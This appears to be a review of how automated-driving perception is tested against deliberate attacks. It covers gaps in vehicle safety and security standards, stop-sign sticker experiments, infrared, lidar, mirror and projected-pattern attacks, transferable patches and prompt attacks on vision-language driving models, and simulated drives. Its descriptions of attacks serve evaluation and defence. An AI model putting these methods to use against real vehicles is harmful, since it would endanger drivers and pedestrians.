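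It is unclear whether ISO/PAS 8800 covers attacks. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* lists cybersecurity among the areas the specification addresses, but no heading in its table of contents mentions security, and its table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. Individual clauses may still deal with robustness to manipulated inputs, but the specification is unlikely to be a substitute for a security process.

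ISO/TS 5083 is the closest of these documents to a general guide for robotaxis. It covers design, testing and post-deployment work for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and mentions cybersecurity only as a topic outlined "in addition" (ISO, 2025). The title of its predecessor, the technical report ISO/TR 4804 (ISO, 2020), included "safety and cybersecurity", but the new title has only "safety". ISO/TS 5083 also exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, including every robotaxi then on the road. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 (ISO, 2025).

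### What an approval authority checks

UN Regulation 155 is the only one of the seven main documents here with the force of law. In countries that require it, a carmaker needs approval under the regulation before selling a new type of vehicle. A government approval authority, or a testing organisation acting on its behalf, assesses compliance.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. First, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that its security measures work. The authority then tests a vehicle of that type, alone or together with the manufacturer, to verify that it has the documented measures. The authority tests a sample of these measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. Insufficient testing by the manufacturer is a ground for refusing approval.

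The regulation has no common pass mark. Each authority chooses its own methods and minimum performance levels and uploads them to a shared database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. The authority's staff should have risk-assessment knowledge, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples, so assessors need some grounding in safety as well as security.

Manufacturers must consider almost seventy examples of vulnerabilities and attack methods. Most concern servers, software updates, communication links and access to data. A few involve sensors, including false satellite-positioning messages, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, illustrated by a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Road signs, camera images and machine-learning models do not appear in any of the examples.

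The countermeasures that UNECE lists fit sensor attacks poorly. For interference with sensors, it lists only security controls on systems with remote access, which would not protect a camera from a bright light aimed at it. Elsewhere, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources, which is more promising, although one attack might deceive several sensors at once. If a listed countermeasure is not sufficient, the manufacturer has to find another.

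| Document | Testing | Who judges | Deliberate manipulation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Tests against safety requirements, fault injection | Assessor independent of the department at ASIL D | Out of scope | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | The developer | Out of scope | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Tests of security requirements and goals | A different person from the author, if an assessment takes place | In scope for electronics, disputed for road signs | Voluntary |
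| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturer's tests, then sample tests by the authority | Approval authority or its testing organisation | Some sensor attacks listed, AI models not mentioned | Binding where a country applies it |
| UL 4600 | Whatever the safety case needs | Independent assessor, possibly in-house | A security plan | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Tests of AI components and systems | The developer, through an assurance argument | No separate clause | Voluntary |
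| ISO/TS 5083 | Verification and validation of the whole ADS | The developer, through evidence of safety | In outline | Voluntary |

### The law in December 2026

The UN approved its rules for automated driving in June 2026 as two parallel documents. One is UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026), for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China.

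UNECE's rules for automated driving systems rely less on fixed tests than traditional vehicle regulations do. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to the same source. UN News reported that simulation tools must meet credibility criteria and that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

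The standard of a competent human driver is hard to apply to attacks. A competent human would hardly notice a sticker on a road sign, even one that fools a neural network, so a car that missed the sign would plainly fall short. But a human has no lidar, so the standard can't be used to decide how well a lidar should resist a false signal.

The UN's cybersecurity group reviewed the cyber requirements in the draft Global Technical Regulation in April 2026, according to a meeting summary from UNECE (2026). UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance on what manufacturers must report, describes a security incident in terms of threats to safety-relevant control units, again emphasizing electronics.

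Regulation 185 is probably not in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but January 2027 is more likely because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months from formal notification to object to a new regulation.

In the European Union, Regulation 155 has been compulsory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which initially allowed approval only in small series. Regulation 185 could become an additional requirement or an alternative to these rules, since EU law uses UN regulations in both ways (European Commission, 2025).

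China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It sets out test methods in more detail than UN Regulation 155, which does not apply in China because the country is not a party to the 1958 agreement. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working group that the national rule for automated driving builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

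The United States does not require government approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and Regulation 155 has no force there. The June vote did not create an American rule either. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of a Global Technical Regulation. If it decides it cannot, it gives the reason in writing. NHTSA asked whether the draft's tests were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing federal standards, and how they might affect innovation.

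Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes how federal regulators continued to ease requirements on manufacturers in the first half of the year, including by looking for safety standards that no longer serve a purpose. One binding security rule does cover automated driving software. In January 2025, the Commerce Department barred such software from suppliers linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Because the rule concerns who wrote the software, a manufacturer can comply without testing whether anyone can deceive the software.

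### The European recommendations of 2021

In 2021, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a report on attacks on AI in cars, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*. In it, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues argued that the industry treated car security as the security of digital systems in general. AI components need additional measures because they follow statistical patterns learned from data, not explicit rules that an engineer could inspect.

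The report includes two component-level demonstrations on a model that recognises traffic signs. In one, small changes to an image containing two signs made the model detect more than 100, with high confidence. In the other, a change resembling a sticker made the model classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Dede and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence at the time came from theory, laboratories and controlled environments.

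Their first recommendation was to validate the security of AI models and data systematically throughout their life. A single assessment during development is not enough, because manufacturers retrain models and attackers change the inputs. Manufacturers should also check that nobody has tampered with the training data. The other four recommendations were to secure the supply chain (including models bought from third parties), build AI into existing security processes, prepare for incidents, and train more people. For the last, they wanted car engineers, machine-learning experts and security experts to work in the same team.

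The report's recommendations were not binding, and under its legal notice the report does not imply a Commission policy position. Some later documents resemble the recommendations. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, includes repeated evaluation after release and fresh validation after retraining, but for safety rather than security, and its introduction does not credit the European report. Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but the UN adopted that rule before the report came out. The version of the regulation in force from January 2025 still had no entry for AI models in its list of threats.

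The EU's AI Act of 2024 came closer. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. However, the Act does not apply those requirements directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. It only requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Standards and general AI law therefore partly reflect the 2021 advice on validating models, but no test that a car must pass clearly corresponds to it.

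Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about safety in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024). They found that car standards lag behind general AI standards in recognising how much a model's behaviour depends on data and how much assurance it needs throughout its life. In their view, fine-tuning a model makes earlier validation obsolete. If so, a security test of a detector before fine-tuning is also weak evidence about its security afterwards.

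### Between the standards, or inside several?

The argument that these documents leave a gap rests on their wording. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers electrical and electronic systems, and UNECE Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components". An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not touch any electronics. On a strict reading, the safety and security teams could each treat this attack as the other's responsibility.

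The opposite reading is that several documents apply at once. The camera and the computer running the detector are electronic components, and the sticker threatens their function even from across the road. Regulation 155 already lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and it requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk." The weakness that the sticker exposes is also a functional insufficiency, so ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply too.

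The second reading of the scope is more convincing. It would be odd if holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor counted as an attack and holding a misleading picture up to a camera did not. But a threat can be within the scope of a regulation and still go untested. Under Regulation 155, the authority concentrates on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. If the manufacturer used one of the ISO/SAE 21434 example methods that give every physical attack a lower rating, sign tampering could come out as a low risk, and the authority would have little reason to include it in its sample. The safety team could also leave out sign tampering because it is deliberate, so it could go untested even though both the security and safety teams had followed their documents.

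An approval authority can prevent this without a change in the law. Its sampling has to focus on high risks but can also cover lower ones, so it could ask a manufacturer to drive the car past a tampered sign.

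## Laboratory tests of sensors and perception models

In most published security tests of automated driving, researchers work without a moving car. They disturb the input to one component, such as the network that detects stop signs, and count the errors. These tests have produced errors in cameras, lidar, radar and newer driving models that combine images with text, sometimes in more than 80 percent of trials. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows how the component performs on undisturbed input and what the researchers counted as a successful attack.

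### How a component-level test works

The tester first picks a target model, which for traffic signs is usually a classifier or a detector. A classifier names the sign in an image cropped to that sign, while a detector must also find the sign in a full scene. A car needs a detector, or a detector followed by a classifier, because its cameras capture whole scenes.

Next, the tester decides how much the attacker is assumed to know. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, which puts this case between white-box and black-box. Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Shen and colleagues classify an attack as black-box if the attacker develops it on one model and uses it on another. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic-sign attacks, states that such transfers are commonly called grey-box. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*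 (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) calls its attacker black-box even though the attacker can read the probability that the model gives to each answer. Shen and colleagues classify attacks that need such scores as grey-box.

The test also needs a comparison with undisturbed input, because models make mistakes without any help. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed small stop signs with and without adversarial changes, photographed them from two distances and ran a detector on the photographs. With one type of change, the results were as follows:

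| Distance | Unaltered signs detected | Altered signs detected | Altered signs missed | Detections lost to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 71% | 55% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 73% | 4% |

The last column is 1 − (altered signs detected ÷ unaltered signs detected). The attack hardly works at 1.5 metres. The detector misses slightly more of the altered signs there than it does closer up, but it also misses most of the unaltered ones.

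Finally, the tester has to define success. A hiding attack succeeds if the detector misses the object. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder, so a 70 percent success rate is more impressive for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one.

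### What testers change

The most common approach is to change the appearance, shape or position of an object in the scene. Of the 54 attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues, 63.0 percent did this, and half of all attacks changed only an object's surface. Another 27.8 percent sent a signal to a sensor, such as laser light to a lidar, radio waves to a radar or false position signals to a satellite receiver. In both cases the car's software is intact but processes misleading input.

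An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data so that it works normally until a chosen trigger appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this, since the model passes them whenever the trigger is absent. The attacker can instead compromise the car's software and change the sensor data after it is recorded. Shen and colleagues classify both as cyber attacks and found only six, or 11.1 percent, compared with 53.8 percent in drone research. They suggest looking at channels specific to automated cars, such as map updates and the link to remote operators.

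### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that carmakers might not need to worry about adversarial signs. In earlier experiments, researchers had photographed printed images from a short distance, usually once each. But as a car approaches a sign, the sign's size and angle in the image keep changing. If an adversarial change works only within a narrow range of distances, the detector will recognise the sign in most of the images. The car could then take a majority vote over recent images and stop.

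The researchers also tested this on the road by attaching printed signs to a real stop sign and driving towards it several times with a detector running in the car. The detector rarely got an altered sign wrong. On one drive, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two images and recognised it in all the others. The researchers thought low resolution and ordinary detector error probably caused the two mistakes.

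The experiment was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it tested changes that nobody had designed to keep working as a camera approached. The group also got one opposite result, when a coarser change aimed at a sign classifier removed 30 percent of detections at 0.5 metres and 77 percent at 1.5 metres. The researchers asked whether someone could make a change that worked under most viewing conditions.

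*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported an attack using black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made the classifier give the wrong answer the researchers intended in 100 percent of the laboratory images and 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The paper also proposed testing in two stages, first in the laboratory and then in the field, because there was no standard method.

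The Illinois group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that the other team had shared. Two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still found the stickered signs. The paper fairly criticized the other team for cropping each frame to the sign before giving it to a classifier, which is a poor substitute for what a detector does. Later attacks did fool detectors.

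In December, three of the same four researchers fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used frames from many videos of a camera approaching a sign to develop their designs, which required large, obvious changes to the sign's pattern. All three designs worked reliably when they inserted them into video digitally, but two fooled the detector only occasionally as printed signs. The third and most extreme design worked better when printed, in what they called suitable circumstances.

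Stronger physical demonstrations followed in 2018. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the researchers covered a stop sign with a printed poster in one test and put two stickers on it in another, and counted the frames in which YOLO missed the sign:

| Change | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) | 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) |

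A majority vote over all the frames would have missed the sign in each of these tests. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) describes ShapeShifter, another attack on detectors, as the first to make a detector report an object of the attacker's choice in place of a stop sign.

Lu and colleagues were right that distance, angle and the choice of target matter, and the lower success rates outdoors fit their argument. But they wrongly took the failure of existing attacks as a sign that attacks in general would fail. Similarly, a model that resists every attack tried in a laboratory test may still be vulnerable to others.

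### What researchers have tested

Most of the work surveyed by Shen and colleagues targets perception. Of that work, 60.0 percent is about cameras and 21.5 percent is about lidar. The attacks are 66.7 percent white-box, 24.1 percent grey-box and 9.3 percent black-box.

A white-box test shows what an attacker with full knowledge of the model could do, so it may overstate what an attacker without that knowledge could do. It is still a sensible test for a manufacturer, which has full access to its own model and can't be sure the model will stay secret.

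Of the surveyed work, 90.5 percent included component-level tests and 25.4 percent included system-level tests, while 74.6 percent included only component-level tests. For camera object detection, the most studied component, 7.4 percent of the work included a system-level test. System-level tests are less common partly because of their cost. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000.

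A later survey, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), covers 48 studies of perception attacks published from 2019 to 2025. Seventeen target cameras, 17 target lidar, seven target radar and seven target systems that combine sensors. In 41 of the studies, the attack changes the raw sensor input. Most studies used recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. The two surveys used different methods to select papers, so the higher share of lidar studies in the later one may not reflect a trend. Robotaxis rely on systems that combine sensors, but attacks on these systems are still a small part of the research.

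The kind of sensor also limits what an attack can do outside the laboratory. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. An attacker who uses a printed pattern against a camera must choose the pattern in advance, but the view and light change as the car moves. An attacker can add only a limited number of false points to a lidar scan, within a narrow angle, and newer lidars have defences such as timing checks. Making a false object appear less than 5 metres from the car is still difficult with modern sensors. False radar signals weaken with distance, and hiding a real object from radar takes a strong signal. A high success rate on recorded lidar data is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work outside the laboratory, unless the researchers also show that real hardware can produce the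 same false points.

### Sensor tests from 2025 and 2026

Zimmer and colleagues tested signs with near-infrared light, which people cannot see but some car cameras record. Unlike a missing sign, a sign lit this way would look normal to other drivers, so they would have no reason to report it. The researchers reached success rates of up to 100 percent across various distances, angles and lighting conditions, and also tested from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They assumed that the camera has no infrared filter and that the car relies on vision alone. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chipmaker OnSemi.

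Ji and colleagues studied visible changes designed to be inconspicuous and reported a success rate of up to 90 percent. They tested four types of traffic-sign model in the white-box setting, checked whether the changes also worked on models they were not made for, and photographed printed versions from several distances and angles.

Some sensor weaknesses produce a wrong distance rather than a wrong label. Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side and measuring how far it shifts between them. On a fence with identical slats, several points seem to match equally well, and choosing the wrong one gives a wrong distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team found this weakness in tests of multiple sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models.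 In one test, the team projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that such errors can also happen naturally, which makes them a safety problem as well. The tests show that the weakness is widespread, but the university's announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often a particular car would misjudge a distance.

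Three papers at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, also measured effects other than wrong labels, according to the abstracts in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). Calipari and colleagues shifted the field of view of cameras and lidars. A 20-degree shift seriously affected lane detection and the car's lidar-based estimate of its own movement, but only slightly affected the confidence of object detection. The software still recognised objects but put them in the wrong place. A monitor that checked only for low confidence would probably miss this error.

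Yahia and colleagues studied how mirrors can make a lidar report a nonexistent object or miss a real one. They measured how these errors depend on distance, angle and mirror size, then built the results into a driving simulator, because current simulators do not model such reflections. The measurements are also useful to safety engineers, since a mirror can be beside a road without an attacker having put it there.

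In the third paper, Xia, Gao and Shi measured how long a camera-based detector took to process images under attack. Their attack adds false objects that slow the detector down while leaving its original detections in place. The delays exceeded the limits for real-time use in safety-critical systems. A test that checked only whether the detector still found the real objects would have missed these delays.

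### Driving models that use language

Researchers have run similar tests on vision-language driving models, some of which can answer questions about a scene as well as plan a route through it. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who cannot inspect or query the target model and so has to prepare the attack on other models. Their attack outperformed earlier methods by an average of 13.43 percent. They defined success broadly, as either a lower score for the model's answers or driving likely to cause an accident. In a trial with real vehicles, the attack reduced the route completion rate by 61.11 percent.

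If attacks transfer easily between models, keeping a model secret offers little protection. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well attacks transfer between three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They put adversarial patches on roadside infrastructure in a crosswalk and a highway scenario. Patches made for one model often worked on another, with transfer rates of 73 to 91 percent. The transferred patches still affected 64.7 to 79.4 percent of the frames in the period when the car had to make its decision.

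Patches transferred better between models whose image-processing parts were both based on CLIP. This weakens the case for using two different models to check each other, since one patch might fool both. However, the test covered only three research models, and the models in commercial cars may have less in common.

A competition at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference tested transfer on a larger scale. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams tried to make driving models answer questions wrongly. Each of the two phases had 200 scenes, with six camera images per scene. Teams could change the images and add text to the end of the questions. They knew the target model in the first phase. Twenty-one teams qualified for the second phase, in which half of the score came from a hidden model.

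The score for each question was (100 − C) × S × 0.99ⁿ, where C is the answer's correctness out of 100, S is the similarity of the altered images to the originals, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of added characters. A language model judged the correctness. If an answer got 20 for correctness, the similarity was 0.9 and the team had added ten characters, the score was 80 × 0.9 × 0.904, or about 65.

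The best score was 56.81 in the first phase and 76.63 in the second. These are not success rates, because the formula does not subtract the mistakes that a model makes on untouched images. A team that changed nothing (S = 1, n = 0) would still score 40 if the model's answers on the untouched images averaged 60 for correctness. The higher score in the second phase does not show that it was easier to attack, since it had new scenes and an additional model, and the teams had had more time to improve.

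The winner of the first phase finished fifth in the second, while the team that placed 18th in the first finished second. Doing well against a known model was therefore a poor guide to doing well when one of the models was hidden, so a manufacturer should include both kinds of test. However, the competition was entirely digital, and an attacker at the roadside cannot directly edit six camera images or add words to the prompt that the car's software sends to its model.

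### Reading a high success rate

A high attack success rate shows that some inputs make the tested model fail under the test conditions. This helps the manufacturer by identifying a weakness to repair. A high rate is also stronger evidence than a low one, which may only mean that the testers used a weak attack.

A success rate reported as "up to" some figure can overstate how well an attack works. Suppose an attack works 70 percent of the time under each of 20 conditions, and researchers test it on ten independent images per condition. The chance that all ten attempts succeed under a given condition is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. The chance that this happens under at least one condition is 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰, or about 44 percent. The researchers could then truthfully report success of "up to 100 percent". The average over all conditions would be more informative, as would the worst result.

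Video creates another problem because neighbouring frames look nearly the same. In the outdoor sticker test of 2018, YOLO missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames. If the frames were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But if they came from five drives, and the result was the same throughout each drive, the test would have only five independent results and a margin of roughly 40 points. Researchers should report the number of separate drives as well as the number of frames.

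An attack's success rate in a laboratory test does not measure how often anyone will attempt it or show whether it would make the car do anything dangerous. Finding out whether the car would behave dangerously requires a test with the complete driving software.

### Defences and attackers who know them

The eight defence papers surveyed by Shen and colleagues contain nine defences. Six check for consistency, for example by comparing what a lidar detects with what stereo cameras detect. The other three are meant to make the model itself harder to fool, for example by including adversarial inputs in its training. All nine are designed to detect attacks or reduce their success rather than prevent them altogether.

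Because attackers can adapt, security researchers recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. Only three of the eight papers report any such test. Nassi and colleagues used existing attack methods on their own defence and found it hard to evade. Liu and colleagues attacked camera and lidar at the same time, and their cross-check still detected the attack. Sun and colleagues designed attacks around the assumptions behind their two defences and could not break either.

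These results are encouraging, but in each case the inventors tested their own defence. Gilmer and colleagues list 18 defences that later turned out to be weaker than reported, which is a good reason to want independent tests. The defence by Liu and colleagues also processed data more slowly than the camera and lidar delivered it, so it was not ready for use in a car.

Many researchers who attack a single sensor recommend adding others. Khan and colleagues found defences based on combining sensors in 16 of their 48 studies, but they often found no evidence that the combination would stop the attack in question. Extra sensors make an attack harder, but researchers still need to test the recommendation against an attacker who knows about all the sensors and tries to deceive them together.

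A defence must also avoid false alarms. Zimmer and colleagues developed a method for detecting their own infrared attack and reported an F1 score of up to 99 percent. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal signs. If half of the test signs are under attack, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. If one sign in 100,000 is under attack, which may still be too high for real roads, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every correct one, and a car that braked at each alarm would be dangerous.

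The University of Florida team tried to fix the cause of its stereo-camera problem. It changed traditional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and it modified AI models to respond differently to these patterns. The team tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors. The repair should help with ordinary fences as well as attacks, because the stripes confuse the software in the same way no matter who put them there. An attacker who knew about the repair could still look for a pattern it fails to recognise, so the next test should be done by someone who has read the code and is trying to defeat the repair.

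## Simulated drives with the complete driving software

Attacks that fool a detector in the laboratory often fail when the detector is part of a complete driving system. In several simulated tests, cars stopped at altered stop signs that their detectors had missed in more than half of the images. In other simulated tests, attacks made cars hit pedestrians, halt on an open road or leave their lane. The outcome often depends on the car's speed, how hard it brakes and how long its software keeps an object in memory after the camera loses it.

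### How the rest of the system absorbs an error

To cause harm, an attack must cross both gaps that Shen and colleagues describe. A change in the world must alter the model's input, and the model's error must then lead to a harmful manoeuvre. A laboratory test with printed signs covers the first gap, but the second needs a test with the complete software.

The tracker compensates for many of the detector's errors. In the software that Shen and colleagues tested, the tracker adds a stop sign once the detector has found it in four images, and removes it only after 40 misses in a row. At 20 images a second, that takes two seconds, and a single detection restarts the count. If the detector misses the sign in 90 percent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all 40 images of a given sequence is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 percent. Even at 98 percent, the chance is only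 45 percent. Real misses tend to cluster, so long runs are more common than they would be if misses were independent.

The car's speed determines where the run of misses has to occur. Suppose the car brakes at 3.4 m/s², as in the same test. For the tracker to have dropped the sign by the time braking should begin, the misses must start at least this far from the stop line:

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in two seconds | Misses must start at |
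|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 18 m | 30 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 27 m | 53 m |

An attack that works only at close range therefore comes too late at ordinary speeds.

However, a tracker that keeps a real sign for two seconds after last detecting it will also keep a false object for two seconds, and the car may brake for it.

### What happens in a closed-loop test

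The tester first connects the driving software to a simulator, which models the streets, the traffic, the sensors and the physics of the car. The car then drives the chosen route without any attack. If it runs a stop sign or hits something on this drive, the tester cannot tell whether an attack would have caused the same failure.

Next, the tester introduces the disturbance, either by placing an object such as an altered sign in the simulated street or by changing the sensor data before it reaches the software. Changing the data is simpler, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cause that change, so the tester needs separate evidence of that.

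A simulated drive is a loop that often repeats 20 times a second. The simulator generates sensor data for the car's current position, the driving software turns this data into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator moves the car accordingly.

The tester repeats the drive and counts the outcomes. The collision rate is the share of drives that end in a collision, and a violation rate is the share in which the car breaks a particular rule, for example by crossing the stop line. Testers may also record lane departures or how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. They often run only ten drives per setting. A car with a 26 percent chance of running a stop sign on each drive would still stop all ten times in about one in 20 such tests.

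Some simulators pause until the software has responded. This makes the results easier to repeat, but it also means that delays in the software don't affect the simulated drive, so an attack that works by causing delays would appear harmless. One such attack, SlowTrack, slows down perception by adding false objects and caused crashes with a success rate of 95 percent, according to a summary by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues.

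### Stop signs that cars obeyed

Shen and colleagues built a test platform called PASS, which connects driving software to a simulator and lets researchers plug in their own attacks and defences. To demonstrate it, they tested three known attacks that hide stop signs, using five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for 45 combinations. The detailed results cover different light and weather conditions only at 25 mph, and only for two of the attacks. They could not reproduce the original results of the third attack, so they generated missed detections at the rates its inventors had published.

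The strongest attack, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90 percent of images within 10 metres. At 10 mph the car ran the sign every time, but at 15 mph and above it always stopped. The other two attacks never caused a violation. Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tracker, which fits the distances in the table above. When the software also got stop sign locations from a detailed map, the car stopped even at 10 mph.

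A related group got a similar result with different methods. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported early tests in which two known attacks had no effect at the usual speeds for roads with stop signs. The full study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), tested five combinations of attack and detector.

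The researchers printed full-size signs, filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band. They then reproduced those rates in a simulator by randomly dropping correct detections. Across the five pairings, the detectors missed the sign in about 45 percent of images on average. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never ran an altered sign if it stopped for the unaltered one.

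The highest miss rate, 71.2 percent for the stickers from the 2018 detector study against YOLO v2, is misleading because the detector also could not find the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, where five of the nine distance bands lay. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers made the sign harder to detect only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car travelling at 25 mph needs to stop even when braking hard.

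### The same attacks, redesigned

Wang and colleagues then redesigned these attacks to take account of the car's braking and tracking. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70 percent on average:

| Detector | Attack | Missed images, all distances | Missed images, critical distances | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
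| YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds at which the car also ran the unaltered sign. The critical distances are those where a detection can still change whether the car stops in time. The overall miss rate does not reliably predict what the car will do. The original stickers produced a miss rate of 71.2 percent and caused no violations, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 produced a miss rate of 62.3 percent and made the car run the sign on every drive at 35 mph.

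The original attacks also succeeded in some settings. The braking distances in the main experiment, about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph, imply braking at roughly 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded against braking that hard, but it succeeded in 20 to 50 percent of drives, depending on the tracker, when the car braked at 3.4 m/s². Stopping from 35 mph at this gentler rate takes 36 metres, and the attack hid the sign in every image beyond 35 metres, so the software could not detect the sign when it should have started braking.

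The group also tested an existing attack in which a printed T-shirt hides its wearer from the detector. Without any redesign, this attack was more effective than those on stop signs and led to a collision in about 47 percent of drives. Speed again made a large difference, with collision rates of 0 to 20 percent at 25 mph and 60 to 100 percent at 35 mph, depending on the detector.

Randomly dropping detections may also have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. If the simulator drew each miss independently, as the paper's description suggests, it broke up the long runs of misses that cause a tracker to drop a sign. The finding that known attacks had no effect therefore applies only to particular attacks on stop signs, in a car that brakes hard. A manufacturer should not treat it as evidence that its own cars would stop.

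### Rules that overrule a misled model

Errors can also disappear after the planning stage. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs, called agents, from a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, drive mainly from camera images. The researchers placed printed patterns in the simulated street and ran the agents' published code unchanged. Without an attack, none of the agents committed an infraction on these routes.

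Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three agents. The car stopped on an open road and failed to complete its route. With TCP, the result was the same in all three trials, while a patch of random noise had no effect.

Attacks meant to make the car steer wrongly failed at first, even though they changed the model's planned path. On a straight road, TCP's model planned a path to the left, towards the opposing lane, but the car kept going straight. TCP and NEAT both have a rule that compares the planned path with the next satellite-positioning target on the route and steers towards the target if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched the rule off in TCP, the same attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of its controller.

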